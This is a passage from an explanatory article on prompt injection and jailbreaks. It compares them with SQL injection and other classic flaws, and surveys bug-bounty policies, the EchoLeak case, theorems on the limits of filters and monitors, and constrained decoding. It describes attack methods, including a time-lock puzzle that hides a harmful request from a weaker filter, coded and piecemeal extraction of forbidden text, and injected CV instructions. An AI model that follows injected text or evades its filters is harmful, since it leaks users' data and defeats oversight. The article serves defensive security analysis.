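| StruQ, out-of-distribution | 45% | 36% |

Zverev and colleagues also tested whether the encoding was responsible. They kept the words of the injected instruction the same but gave it the vectors for instructions instead of those for data. The model then followed it nearly twice as often, which is stronger causal evidence than a probe's reading.

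Still, the attacks often worked. The encoding gives the first layer a reliable label, but the model has to learn how to use it, and later layers still mix data with instructions. An earlier method by Wu and colleagues, which adds a learned vector to each data token, barely improved results on average in the same tests. With that method, probes could separate data from instructions perfectly at first, but in later layers they did little better than on standard models. Probes did better in later layers with the rotation. The experiments covered only single exchanges, in which the software can identify exactly which text is data, and used standard benchmarks instead of attacks designed to defeat the rotation.

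Su, Yang and colleagues (2026) go further in *Multi-Stream LLMs* and give each role its own stream of tokens. The model reads the streams in parallel, and each token carries a learned vector for its stream. They report better resistance to prompt injection, but Edelman and colleagues say that neither this team nor Wu's tested imitation tags. Tokens in one stream can still attend to earlier tokens in all the others, so a web page can still influence the reply.

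Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no method within a shared representation can guarantee separation. Part of their argument concerns how well anyone could identify the source of a token from its vector. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

$$\frac{1}{2}(1-D)$$

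where *D* is the total variation distance between the two sets of vectors, which is 0 if their distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. A distance of 0.9 would leave an error rate of at least 5%.

Instructions and data share a vocabulary, so their single-word vectors in a standard model are certain to overlap to some extent. Pant and colleagues assume that the vectors deeper inside the model also overlap. This deeper overlap is not inevitable, because the small transformer with η = 0 identifies the source correctly in every conversation up to a fixed length.

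Their argument also does not cover designs that process trusted and untrusted text in separate networks, or that block attention from one to the other. Such designs could enforce a real boundary, but the recruiter's assistant would still need a way to use the CV's contents. Software outside the model can also limit what an assistant can do after an injection succeeds.

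## How does this differ from a vulnerability in ordinary software?

A vulnerability in ordinary software is usually a mistake in a particular piece of code, and correcting that code removes it. When an adversarial prompt works, the model's software is usually running as its programmers intended. The unwanted reply comes from probabilities the model learned in training, so there may be no single mistake to correct. The distinction isn't sharp, because some ordinary exploits also depend on chance, and many attacks on AI products require both an adversarial prompt and an ordinary software flaw.

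### What makes something a flaw?

A classic vulnerability lets an attacker make a program depart from its specification in a way that breaks a security rule. An exploit is the input that does so. *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (Dullien, 2017) defines both terms precisely, starting from the program the developer meant to write. It models that program as a machine with a fixed set of states and a rule for what each input does in each state.

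Real software imitates this intended machine on a general-purpose computer, whose memory can hold far more combinations of values than the intended machine has states. A bug or hardware fault can leave the memory in a combination that corresponds to nothing in the design, which Dullien calls a weird state. The program keeps applying its usual rules, but to values its developer never planned for. An attacker can then steer the program by choosing further inputs, much as a programmer chooses instructions. Dullien calls the result a weird machine, and defines an exploit as a program for it that violates a security property.

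Dullien's example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 secrets, each under its own 32-bit password. Its security property is that an attacker who makes *n* requests obtains someone else's secret with a probability of at most

$$\frac{n}{2^{32}}$$

A million requests would give a chance of about 0.02%.

Dullien wrote two versions of this server and assumed that an attacker could flip one chosen bit in its memory. The first version keeps the secrets in a plain row of slots. Dullien proves that an attacker without the flipped bit could achieve the same results with at most 10,000 more requests, so the flip gives the attacker almost no advantage. In the second version, each record also stores the location of the next one. A flipped bit can make that location point into the middle of a record, and the program then reads one of the attacker's own stored secrets as a password. After some preparation,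 the attacker needs only two more ordinary requests to get the other person's secret.

The server's security property is a probability, so a system can involve chance and still have an exact specification. A language model's code has one too, and a jailbreak doesn't violate it. The program computes the logits, applies softmax and picks a token, all as designed. A developer could instead set a rule for the model's behaviour, such as

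$$P(\text{harmful reply} \mid x) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every prompt } x$$

A limit on harmful replies has the same form as the server's rule. But judges disagree about which replies are harmful, whereas a password either matches or doesn't. Developers also test these limits on samples of prompts, while Dullien's proof covers every strategy available to the attacker, including those nobody has thought of.

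### SQL injection and its repair

SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose a recruiter's website finds a CV by joining the name that someone types to the rest of a command. For an applicant called Smith, the database receives:

```sql
SELECT cv FROM applicants WHERE name = 'Smith'
```

The apostrophes mark where the name begins and ends. For an applicant called O'Brien, it receives:

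```sql
SELECT cv FROM applicants WHERE name = 'O'Brien'
```

The database treats "O" as the whole name and parses "Brien" as part of the command, which causes an error. In an attack called SQL injection, an attacker could use the same flaw to add a valid command, which the database would run.

The developer could make the program look for dangerous characters and disarm them, but that works only if it catches every one. A parameterised query avoids the problem altogether:

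```sql
SELECT cv FROM applicants WHERE name = ?
```

The question mark is a slot for a single value. The database first parses the command, which means working out what the command tells it to do. The name arrives separately and goes into the slot. If *x* is the name, *a* and *b* are the fixed text on either side of it, and *q* is the command with the slot, the two versions are

$$\text{joined:}\quad \text{run}(\text{parse}(a + x + b))$$

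$$\text{parameterised:}\quad \text{run}(\text{parse}(q),\, x)$$

In the second version, parse(*q*) doesn't contain *x*, so the result is the same for every name. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), stresses that the database engine can never interpret the input as an instruction. The developer doesn't need a list of dangerous names, and the search for O'Brien now works. The flaw would return only if other code joined the name to a command.

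### The step that a prompt lacks

Now suppose that the recruiter uses an AI assistant, and its developer joins an instruction to score a CV to the text of the CV. The assistant's input resembles the joined query, but there is no equivalent of the parameterised one:

| Step | Joined query | Parameterised query | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining instruction and input | One string | Two separate items | One sequence of tokens, perhaps with role tags |
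| Fixing what the instruction is | The database parses everything together | The database parses the command without the input | No such step |
| Producing the result | The input can change the command | The input can change only the value in the slot | The input can change the probability of every token |

Role tags partly accomplish the first step, since the software can use them to mark where the CV begins and ends. The second step is missing. In most current models, later text doesn't alter the internal vectors for earlier text, so the model has in a sense processed the instruction before it reaches the CV. But the CV can still affect what the model does, because the vector *h* that determines the next token draws on both the instruction and the CV, and the weight each gets depends on training.

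David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that there is no distinction between data and instructions inside a language model, because "there is only ever 'next token'". He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection, and that developers who assume the two are alike may rely on defences that don't work.

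Trained models do represent the source of text internally, though they sometimes confuse one role with another, and researchers have built models that encode instructions and data differently. It is therefore too strong to claim that models make no distinction between instructions and data. The argument depends only on the weaker claim that nothing in a standard model enforces this distinction for every input. David C also hedges his conclusion, writing that there is a "good chance" no complete repair will come.

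*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) treats prompt injection as a modern form of the classic injection flaws in web software. It cites CWE-1427, an entry for prompt injection in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, whose title refers to "improper neutralization" of input. The comparison is fair about how the attack gets in, since in both cases a developer mixes untrusted text with trusted text, but it is misleading as a guide to repair. A program can neutralise an apostrophe because SQL's grammar defines exactly what an apostrophe does, whereas no grammar defines which English sentences a model will treat as instructions.

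### An inherently confusable deputy

David C suggests comparing prompt injection with another classic flaw, the confused deputy, in which someone tricks a program into using privileges that they lack themselves. Suppose a backup program can read every file on a shared computer and copies any file that a user names. A user who isn't allowed to open the payroll file can ask the backup program for a copy. To fix this, the program should check that the user has permission to read the file before copying it.

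The recruiter's assistant is in a similar position if it can send email, because it has access to the recruiter's mailbox and the author of a CV does not. The same repair would require the assistant to know whether a request to send an email came from the recruiter or the CV. The backup program gets the user's identity from the operating system, but a language model has to infer from the text who is asking, and the attacker wrote some of that text. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable", meaning that no check inside the model can remove the risk.

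He recommends that developers assume an attacker who gets text into the input can use any tool the assistant has, and that they limit those tools with ordinary code, which doesn't depend on the model's judgement. If a company can't accept the remaining risk, he thinks it may have to do without a language model for that task.

The history of SQL injection also shows that a complete fix does not guarantee safety. According to David C, people first described the flaw in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and better defaults made the flaw rare only after a decade of break-ins and leaks. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to most of their software, this time with no complete fix to adopt.

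### The telephone whistle

Telephone engineers once had the same problem of mixing commands with data. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) describes how people in the 1960s made free calls from AT&T pay phones by playing a tone of 2,600 hertz, which a toy whistle from a cereal box could produce. The tone worked because the telephone network sent its control signals down the same line as the callers' voices.

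AT&T could change the tones, complicate them or try to keep them secret, but each measure stopped only particular tricks. The lasting fix was Signaling System 7, a new system that became a standard in the 1980s. It carried control signals on a separate channel, so tones whistled into a phone could no longer control the network. Austria's national computer emergency team, CERT.at (2025), makes the same comparison. It also describes an actor who slipped a wedding promise into a colleague's script, raising the question of whether the colleague who said the line on stage was performing or making a real vow.

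Schneier argues that language models can't just follow the telephone network's example, because people want the text they supply to change what the model does. A CV has to affect the model's recommendation, whereas a caller's voice never needed to control the switch. He adds that models modify themselves in response to input. This is true of training but not of prompts, though the comparison doesn't depend on it. He expects that someone will eventually find a way to separate data from control, so he treats the problem as a limitation of current designs, not a permanent one.

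### How the two kinds of weakness compare

The table sets a classic flaw such as SQL injection beside a weakness in a model's behaviour:

| | Classic vulnerability | Weakness in model behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Often exact for every input | Mostly general policies and examples |
| Location of the fault | Particular code or a design decision | Learned parameters, with no one line at fault |
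| Reproducibility | Usually the same result each time | May work only sometimes, and may change when the model does |
| Repair | Correct the code | Retrain, filter text or limit the model's tools |
| Proof of repair | Sometimes an argument that covers every input | Tests on a sample of prompts |
| Disclosure | Established channels and public records | Often a separate channel, with many reports excluded |

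Companies' experience with bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, supports several of these rows. Brown and Jaycox (2024) write in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that configuring and instructing these systems in ordinary language makes it harder to say what counts as a bug. Google's staff also struggled to reproduce the reported behaviour, even when a report came with a clear video. When an attempt failed, they couldn't tell whether they had made a mistake, the report was wrong, or the behaviour happened only about once in a hundred tries.

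They would need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing such a behaviour at least once. Checking a repair takes just as much work, and the result applies only to the prompt in the report, whose wording an attacker could change. With the parameterised query, someone can read one line of code and see that every name is safe.

Brown and Jaycox also report evidence against a sharp contrast with ordinary software. In the first year of its bug bounty programme for generative AI products, Google received more than 140 reports, and about one in six led to a product change, much the same as in Google's bug bounties generally. However, the programme excluded jailbreaks, so the figure is little evidence of how often Google could repair a model's behaviour.

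### Where is the fault in practice?

Most vulnerabilities in AI software don't involve what a model writes. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,888 recorded vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components used with language models. Five security researchers reviewed them by hand and found only 41 in which the model was a necessary part of the exploit. In one of the others, opening a malicious model file could run an attacker's code before the model had processed any prompts.

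In 20 of the 41 flaws, software ran code or expressions the model had written. In seven, it ran database queries from the model, and in another seven, the model chose or filled in an action for a tool. In the other seven, software displayed or processed the model's output unsafely. The flaws tended to be serious, and 51% had the highest severity rating, "critical".

Ma and colleagues tested whether AI coding agents could fix these vulnerabilities by repairing the software around the model. They tested the patches by replaying fixed malicious outputs instead of generating new ones with a model. A successful patch therefore makes malicious output harmless, but leaves the model just as likely to produce it. The agents did worse on these flaws than on others. A common failure was a patch that blocked the attack or kept the software working, but not both.

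*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) finds no distinct weakness of language models in 295 security advisories on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The largest group of advisories covered familiar injection flaws, including SQL injection. This is good evidence about the code in these packages but weak evidence that model behaviour is an ordinary kind of flaw, because developers write advisories about software packages and seldom publish one when a model answers a question it should have refused.

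### What do companies accept as a vulnerability?

The rules for reporting flaws show where companies draw the line. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, studied 264 companies that sell AI products. More than a third had no public way to report a vulnerability, and only 18% mentioned AI in their policies. Among the policies that addressed each problem, the share that accepted reports varied widely:

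| Type of report | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| False statements by the model | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but the companies' reasons for excluding reports match the comparison above. Some regarded the behaviour as normal for a language model, and others said nobody could reproduce it consistently or fix it directly. The most common reason was that the report showed no clear effect on security.

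That last reason helps explain why companies take prompt injection more seriously than jailbreaking. A jailbreak usually affects only the conversation of the person who wrote it, while an injection can harm someone else. Under Microsoft's severity guide, an injection is "critical" if it lets an attacker steal another user's data without the user doing anything, and "important" if the user has to click on something. If it only influences what the model writes, Microsoft counts it as a content issue and assesses it separately. The same weakness in the model can therefore fall into any of these three categories, depending on what the product allows.

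Google drew a similar line in 2023. Its rules accepted injections that secretly changed a victim's account but excluded jailbreaks in a user's own session (Google, 2023). In October 2025, Google replaced them with a separate programme for AI products. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment problems are now out of scope as "content-related issues". The programme still pays for attacks that change or leak a victim's data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* adds that it covers flaws in which interaction with a language model is integral. An injection that leads to stolen data should therefore still qualify, because of the theft rather than the injection itself.

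OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty in March for safety problems that don't count as security vulnerabilities. It covers prompt injections that hijack a user's agent, but only if they work at least half the time. This threshold makes reports easier to check, but it excludes an injection that works on 10% of attempts, which would still be dangerous if the attacker could keep trying. Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI sometimes runs private bounties for particular kinds, such as those involving biological risks. OpenAI may also pay for problems not on its list if the report identifies "actionable, discrete remediation steps", but there are rarely such steps for an attack that works by shifting a model's probabilities.

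Public vulnerability records make much the same distinction. A CVE number identifies a publicly disclosed vulnerability, so that everyone affected can refer to the same flaw and check whether they have fixed it. OpenAI's policy is to assign these numbers to technical flaws in its own products, but not to jailbreaks or other problems with model behaviour. NVIDIA argues that CVEs exist to track "discrete, fixable weaknesses" and should be assigned to applications rather than models, since every model of a given type is open to the same families of attack. NVIDIA releases models itself, so it has an interest in this view. According to minutes of the CVE Board, which oversees the numbering system, a working group on AI also found that most problems arise in applications. But the group's draft guidance does cover prompt injection.

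### EchoLeak, a prompt injection with a CVE number

The best-known case is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's messages and files, leak confidential data to an outsider without the victim clicking on anything. The researchers told Microsoft in January 2025 (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*). Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and both Microsoft and the researchers published in June. Microsoft knew of no real attacks.

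This is how disclosure of an ordinary vulnerability should go. It worked because, besides misleading the model, the attack had to get past a filter that removed links from replies and a rule about which websites the user's browser could contact. Both are ordinary software, with faults that a programmer can find and correct. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's later changes included removing certain links and images from incoming outside content, and reportedly adding an option to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts. Such changes can close the route the data left by without making the model any better at telling data from instructions.

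Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as a variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Each product combined access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. Repairing one product's link filter doesn't protect other products with the same combination.

Even the official classification of EchoLeak has varied. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's copy of the record, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10 and files it under command injection. The GCVE version (2025), updated in November 2026, files it under injection in general. Neither uses CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection. CIRCL, a computer security centre in Luxembourg, lists 32 vulnerabilities under that entry, but such a count misses cases filed elsewhere, like EchoLeak.

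### Classic exploits that depend on chance

Many exploits of ordinary software work only some of the time, so chance alone doesn't distinguish them from adversarial prompts. In a race condition, the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. For example, a program might check that a user is allowed to open a file and then open it a moment later. An attacker who swaps the file in between gets around the check, but each attempt needs lucky timing. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same parts of a memory chip so often that nearby bits sometimes flip. Dullien describes real hardware as only "probabilistically deterministic" for this reason. Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* likewise uses the term "weird machine" to cover ways of influencing a program "reliably or probabilistically".

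Some software defences add randomness on purpose. Many exploits depend on knowing where something is in memory, so operating systems place programs at random addresses. With 16 bits of randomness, a guess has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being right. If the system picks a new position for each guess, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once grows with the number of guesses, as it does with repeated attempts against a language model.

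An attacker can choose words that make a language model more likely to comply, but no guess at the defender's 16 random bits is better than any other. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request once in 65,536 times, the same odds as a single guess at those bits. In the earlier mixture example, each sentence of a prompt carried 5 nats of evidence, so three such sentences would raise the chance of compliance to 98%. On the defender's side, adding eight bits of randomness would multiply the expected number of guesses by 256. If training made compliance 256 times rarer, the attacker would need little more than one extra sentence to offset it. Real prompts can face diminishing returns, so the gap may be smaller than in this example.

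In ordinary software, however, the defender can lose control over the odds if a second flaw reveals part of the program's memory, letting the attacker read the address instead of guessing it. Dullien doubts that randomisation holds up for long against someone who attacks the same program repeatedly, especially if nothing stops them from reading important parts of its memory. Attackers can also sometimes arrange memory in advance to improve their chances. But in these cases the developer can look for the leak or the unsafe operation and fix it. Developers can't remove a language model's sensitivity to its input in the same way, because the model needs it to answer any question.

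Repairs to ordinary software can also be incomplete. Dullien notes that experts have repeatedly declared flaws impossible to exploit and been wrong, and that attackers have found ways around one general defence after another. The parameterised query is an unusually complete repair, because it lets the developer remove the input from the one step that matters. A large program written in a language that allows memory errors may hold many undiscovered flaws, and no one can prove it safe either. But its developers can repair each flaw once they find it.

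### Is it more like deceiving a person?

Perhaps a confidence trick is the better comparison. Piao and colleagues quote a policy in which Amazon describes generated content as "susceptible to solicitation and social engineering". Social engineering is the security industry's term for manipulating people. Like a language model, a human assistant receives instructions and information through the same channel, has no exact specification, and can't be patched. Training makes people harder to fool, but they can still be fooled, so employers limit what any one employee can do alone.

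A reader of Schneier's essay objected by asking whether anyone could trust a human assistant who could be tricked. Schneier replied that human and AI assistants both make mistakes, and that it matters whether they make the same kinds. He wrote that people have had thousands of years to learn how human assistants go wrong, while AI assistants are new and still changing.

A string of apparently meaningless tokens can make a model comply, but would only puzzle a person. Someone who has refused the same odd request many times will probably become suspicious and warn a colleague. A model starts each new conversation with the same parameters and no memory of earlier attempts, unless the provider's software keeps track of them. An attacker can also download an open-weight model and test thousands of prompts in private before using one, but can't rehearse on an exact copy of a person they plan to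 deceive.

Scale is another difference. A trick that fools one clerk may fail on the next, but every customer of an AI product may be using the same model with much the same system prompt, so an attack that works on one may work on the others. The public record for EchoLeak lists the attack as automatable. A company can still use the precautions it applies to staff, such as having a second person approve large payments, but it can't assume, as it might with a new employee, that an attacker will get only a few chances.

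## Can the weakness be removed in principle?

No one has proved that adversarial prompts must succeed against every possible language model, nor has anyone built a general-purpose model that provably resists them. The theorems published so far rule out particular kinds of perfect defence. Most concern filters, which are programs that check a prompt before the model reads it or a reply before the user sees it. Some assume conditions far from those of any real system.

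### Judging what an output means

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no filter can reliably judge the meaning of everything a model writes. They begin with programs, which many models can write. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish running. If a filter could tell, for every program, whether it will ever delete a user's files, it could be used to solve Turing's problem. For any program *Q*, someone could write a new program that first runs *Q* in isolation, where it can't touch the files, and then deletes them. The new program deletes the files if and only if *Q* finishes, so the filter would also determine whether *Q* finishes. No such filter can therefore exist. Rice's theorem extends this result to every non-trivial property of what programs do.

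Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, give the exact condition for a model that could produce any finite text. A perfect filter, which blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one, exists if and only if some algorithm can decide whether any given output is forbidden. A list of banned phrases meets this condition. A ban on false statements of arithmetic doesn't, and neither does a ban on programs that ever perform a certain action. (A ban on programs that do so within a million steps does, because the filter can run them for a million steps.)

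If no such algorithm exists, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes, but they may still be rare. Amer and colleagues prove that for any typical pattern of use and any error rate above zero, some filter blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks permitted outputs at a rate below the chosen one. The filter passes a long, finite list of approved texts and blocks the rest. The theorem doesn't provide a method for compiling the list.

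Real models also have a length limit, so they have a finite number of possible outputs, and a table with a verdict for every output could in principle be perfect. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to real computers. But even short outputs are far too numerous for anyone to write the table.

### Codes and harmless parts

Glukhov and colleagues prove a separate result for outputs of limited length. They assume that a model can write its answer in any reversible code a user describes, that the filter checks only the output, and that a coded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the user can decode it. For any forbidden text and any permitted one, some code turns the first into the second. The permitted text might therefore be the forbidden one in coded form, so a strict filter must block it. The same reasoning applies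 to every permitted text, so the filter can be consistent only if it allows everything or nothing.

However, the proof allows codes designed for one particular message. Someone would already need a set of dangerous instructions to design a code that turns them into "Good morning". Glukhov and colleagues note that attackers usually don't know the answer in advance, so they would have to use a general method such as encryption. Encrypted text normally looks like gibberish, which a filter can block. The theorem also doesn't cover a filter that reads the prompt as well as the reply.

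A user can also assemble a harmful answer from harmless parts, which Glukhov and colleagues call a mosaic prompt. Their example is ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Its separate functions can have legitimate uses, so a filter that checks one conversation at a time may find nothing to block. But the user has to know how to divide the task and combine the parts. To request a text letter by letter, for example, a user must already know the text.

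In theory, even a model with only two permitted replies could leak a text one bit at a time if it reliably followed instructions about which reply to give. At eight bits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 replies. But a provider that limits or compares a user's requests has a good chance of noticing the attack.

### Filters weaker than the model

Filters are usually much smaller than the models they protect, because a large one would make every reply slower and more expensive. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that this difference can let a harmful request past the filter. In their proof, an attacker hides the request behind a calculation that the model has time to do and the filter does not.

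The calculation is a time-lock puzzle, a way of locking a message so that nobody can read it without a set amount of work. In the version they use, the solver must find

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

where *n* is the product of two secret primes, and "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. The only known way to do this without the primes is to square *r* a total of *t* times, one squaring after another. With *r* = 2, *t* = 10 and *n* = 77, ten squarings give 16. The person who set the puzzle knows that 77 = 7 × 11 and has a shortcut: the remainder when 2¹⁰ is divided by (7 − 1)(11 − 1) = 60 is 4, and 2⁴ = 16. In a real puzzle *n* would have hundreds of digits and *t* would be enormous, so setting it would be quick and solving it slow.

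A locked request would still look suspicious by itself, so Ball and colleagues also disguise it. Any program that writes varied, harmless prompts makes many random choices. They replace those choices with the locked request, which looks random to anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle. A fast filter therefore can't distinguish the resulting prompts from ordinary ones. The model in the proof recovers the choices from the prompt's wording, solves the puzzle and obeys the request.

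That model is built for the purpose, and Ball and colleagues admit that its behavior is "contrived". The theorem proves that such models exist, but doesn't show that any commercial model is one. In the version published as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), they reply that an outside body that can't inspect a model needs a filter that works for all models, so one exception is enough to rule a filter out. This is a good argument for giving auditors access to a model's weights, but it is weaker when a company filters its own model and knows how it works. The theorem also doesn't apply to a filter with as much computing time as the model. The title of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) is therefore broader than the theorem supports.

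A further theorem covers filters that check replies, even filters that run for longer than the model. It applies when the harm lies in consequences that would take far longer to work out than the filter runs. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. They concede that a filter for replies is easy to build where harm is easy to recognize.

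### Rewriting prompts and training on more of them

Some defences rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that no such defence can leave safe prompts unchanged, make every output safe and also be continuous, meaning that similar prompts get similar rewrites. Suppose prompts lie on a line from 0 to 1 according to how dangerous the model's output would be, and only those below 0.5 are safe. The defence has to leave 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. Continuity then forces it to leave 0.5 unchanged too, even though 0.5 is not safe.

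Bhatt and colleagues checked the proof by computer, but the theorem covers few real defences. It doesn't apply to a filter that rejects everything above a cut-off, because such a filter isn't continuous. It also doesn't cover training or filters for replies. The basic result proves only that some prompt lies exactly at the threshold. Proving that there is a region of unsafe prompts requires a further assumption about how steeply the danger rises.

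Pant and colleagues make a similar claim about training. They want a model to decide whether to refuse a request or use a tool based on what the input means, not how it is encoded. Because any request can be encoded in endless ways and training covers only some of them, they conclude that training can never guarantee the right decision on the rest. Examples alone can't provide that guarantee, but a model may still behave correctly without it. In their own small test, two open-weight models refused the harmful requests under all five kinds of injection.

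Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) tested in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* whether filters can remove the harmful outputs that alignment training leaves possible. As they allowed their filters more queries, the estimated rate of harmful output fell and then levelled off above zero for every model. But they identified harm by keywords, so some of the remaining outputs may have been harmless text that contained those words.

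### What constrained decoding can guarantee

Software can make some outputs truly impossible by changing the decoding step. In constrained decoding, it sets the probability of every forbidden next token to zero and rescales the others. If *A* is the set of allowed tokens at this point in the text, the new distribution is

$$P_A(v) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{P(v)}{\sum_{u \in A} P(u)} & \text{if } v \in A \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

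Constrained decoding uses a fixed rule to decide which tokens the model may output, whereas top-p sampling uses their probabilities. The rule can be a list of labels or a grammar, and it allows a token only if a valid output can still follow. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2026) presents a program with a computer-checked proof that it selects exactly the tokens the grammar allows.

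Suppose that a recruiter's assistant may answer only with a score from 1 to 10, each of them a single token. With invented numbers, the table shows what happens to a weak CV, first without an added instruction and then with one that raises the logit of "10" by 5:

| Next token | Unconstrained | Constrained | Constrained, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3" | 30% | 60% | 15% |
| "10" | 1% | 2% | 75% |
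| The other eight scores | 19% | 38% | 10% |
| Anything else | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Because this assistant can only output one of ten scores, no CV can make it write an email or reveal another applicant's address in its answer. But the constraint doesn't change the relative probabilities of those scores, so an attacker can still get the wrong one. It also prevents the model from warning that a CV contains an instruction, unless the developer adds a label for suspicious documents. If other software acts on the score automatically, a wrong score may be enough for the attack to succeed.

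The method works for form because a program can check, after every token, whether a valid output is still possible. *ChopChop* (2025) extends it to some properties of meaning, but only ones that a program can also check. For a rule such as "nothing harmful", the checker would have to be a classifier, which would guarantee only that the classifier had approved the text. Text with a valid form can also have almost any content. If the format includes a free-text field, the model can write anything there.

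Constraints can improve the content of answers as well as their form. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that they generally make answers more accurate by moving probability from invalid answers to valid ones. But *GrammarRL* (2026) points out that the software checks only whether a valid ending exists, not how much probability the model assigns to it. Improving form and content does not protect against an attacker who can choose part of the input.

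### Does an attack that exists matter?

An attack may exist without anyone being able to find it. Even if someone can, it may cost too much or do too little harm to matter. The theorems mostly support the claim that attacks exist:

| Result | An attack exists | It can be found | It is cheap | It does serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues, on prompts as evidence | Yes, if the model contains a suitable bad component | Partly, by sampling from that component | Not shown | Not shown |
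| Glukhov and colleagues, on coded outputs | Yes, if the model can use any code | Only if the user has a suitable code | Not shown | Not shown |
| Amer and colleagues, on perfect filters | Filter errors exist if no algorithm can decide the rule | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Ball and colleagues, on weak filters for prompts | Yes, for a purpose-built model | Yes, for that model | Yes, for that model | Assumed |
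| Bhatt and colleagues, on rewriting prompts | Yes, at the safety threshold | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Pant and colleagues, on training | Not shown, only that examples can't rule it out | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

Amer and colleagues offer a simple way to connect these claims. If a share α of all uses comes from attackers, each of whom gets a forbidden output with probability σ, and each such output does at least λ of damage, the expected loss per use is at least

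$$\alpha \sigma \lambda$$

Suppose that one use in 10,000 is an attack and 1% of attacks succeed. The expected loss is a tenth of a cent per use if a successful attack does $1,000 of damage, but $1,000 per use if it does $1 billion, which makes the same filter unacceptable. Proving that an attack exists isn't enough to determine σ, which also depends on how easily attackers can find the attack and how much they will spend.

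### Managing the flaw or raising the cost

Some researchers think the flaw can only be managed. Charles Ye, who led the work on role confusion, told MIT Technology Review in July 2026 that there was "a real probability" that it was "fundamentally unsolvable", according to an excerpt on Slashdot. Pant and colleagues compare prompt injection with buffer overflows, in which excess input spills into other parts of memory and may run as code. Containing buffer overflows took about three decades of overlapping measures, including safer programming languages. On this view, which David C shares, any guarantees have to come from outside the model.

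Such guarantees are possible. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions if it sees every action and can stop each one in time. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes an agent system that labels every piece of data by its source. The paper's main theorem sets out limits on how untrusted data can affect trusted results, and a version of it holds even when the attacker chooses all the untrusted input.

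But a total ban on influence would be too strict for an assistant that has to assess CVs. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) therefore compares an agent with an otherwise identical one whose model never obeys untrusted text, and counts the first as secure if it has no leaks that the second lacks. Dongol used a proof checker to prove or refute this property for several designs. None of this helps much when the harm lies in the text itself, as in a jailbreak, because the monitor has to judge what the text means.

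Others hold that a defence need only make attacks impractical. Encryption works this way. Anyone could break a message by trying every key, but 2¹²⁸ keys are too many to try. Antivirus software is useful too, although Fred Cohen showed in the 1980s that no algorithm can recognize every virus. Amer and colleagues recommend that safety rules state a tolerated error rate for a particular use and kind of attacker. They add that blocking more isn't automatically safer, since a filter may withhold a warning that someone needs. Glukhov and colleagues, despite their impossibility results, recommend access controls and user monitoring to reduce the risk.

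The comparison with encryption makes language models look more secure than they are, because in the theorem of Wolf and colleagues a slightly longer prompt can offset a large reduction in bad behaviour. But no theorem sets an upper limit on how much effort an attack on an ordinary model could require, so whether attacks can be made hard enough has to be measured. They may become hard enough to protect a shop's chatbot but not a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, where a single successful attack could be a disaster.

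A better design might still remove part of the weakness. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats it as an open question whether anyone can build a practical language model that provably separates instructions from data. Such a model would prevent many prompt injections but not jailbreaks, because jailbreaks come from the user, whose instructions the model is supposed to follow in most other matters.

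## How well do defences hold in practice?

On the strongest current models, defences stop nearly all published attacks. But attacks designed for a particular defence usually still get past it.

An attack on a deployed assistant has several obstacles to overcome. Suppose a CV contains an instruction to forward the recruiter's email to a stranger. For a particular wording *x*, the chance of harm is

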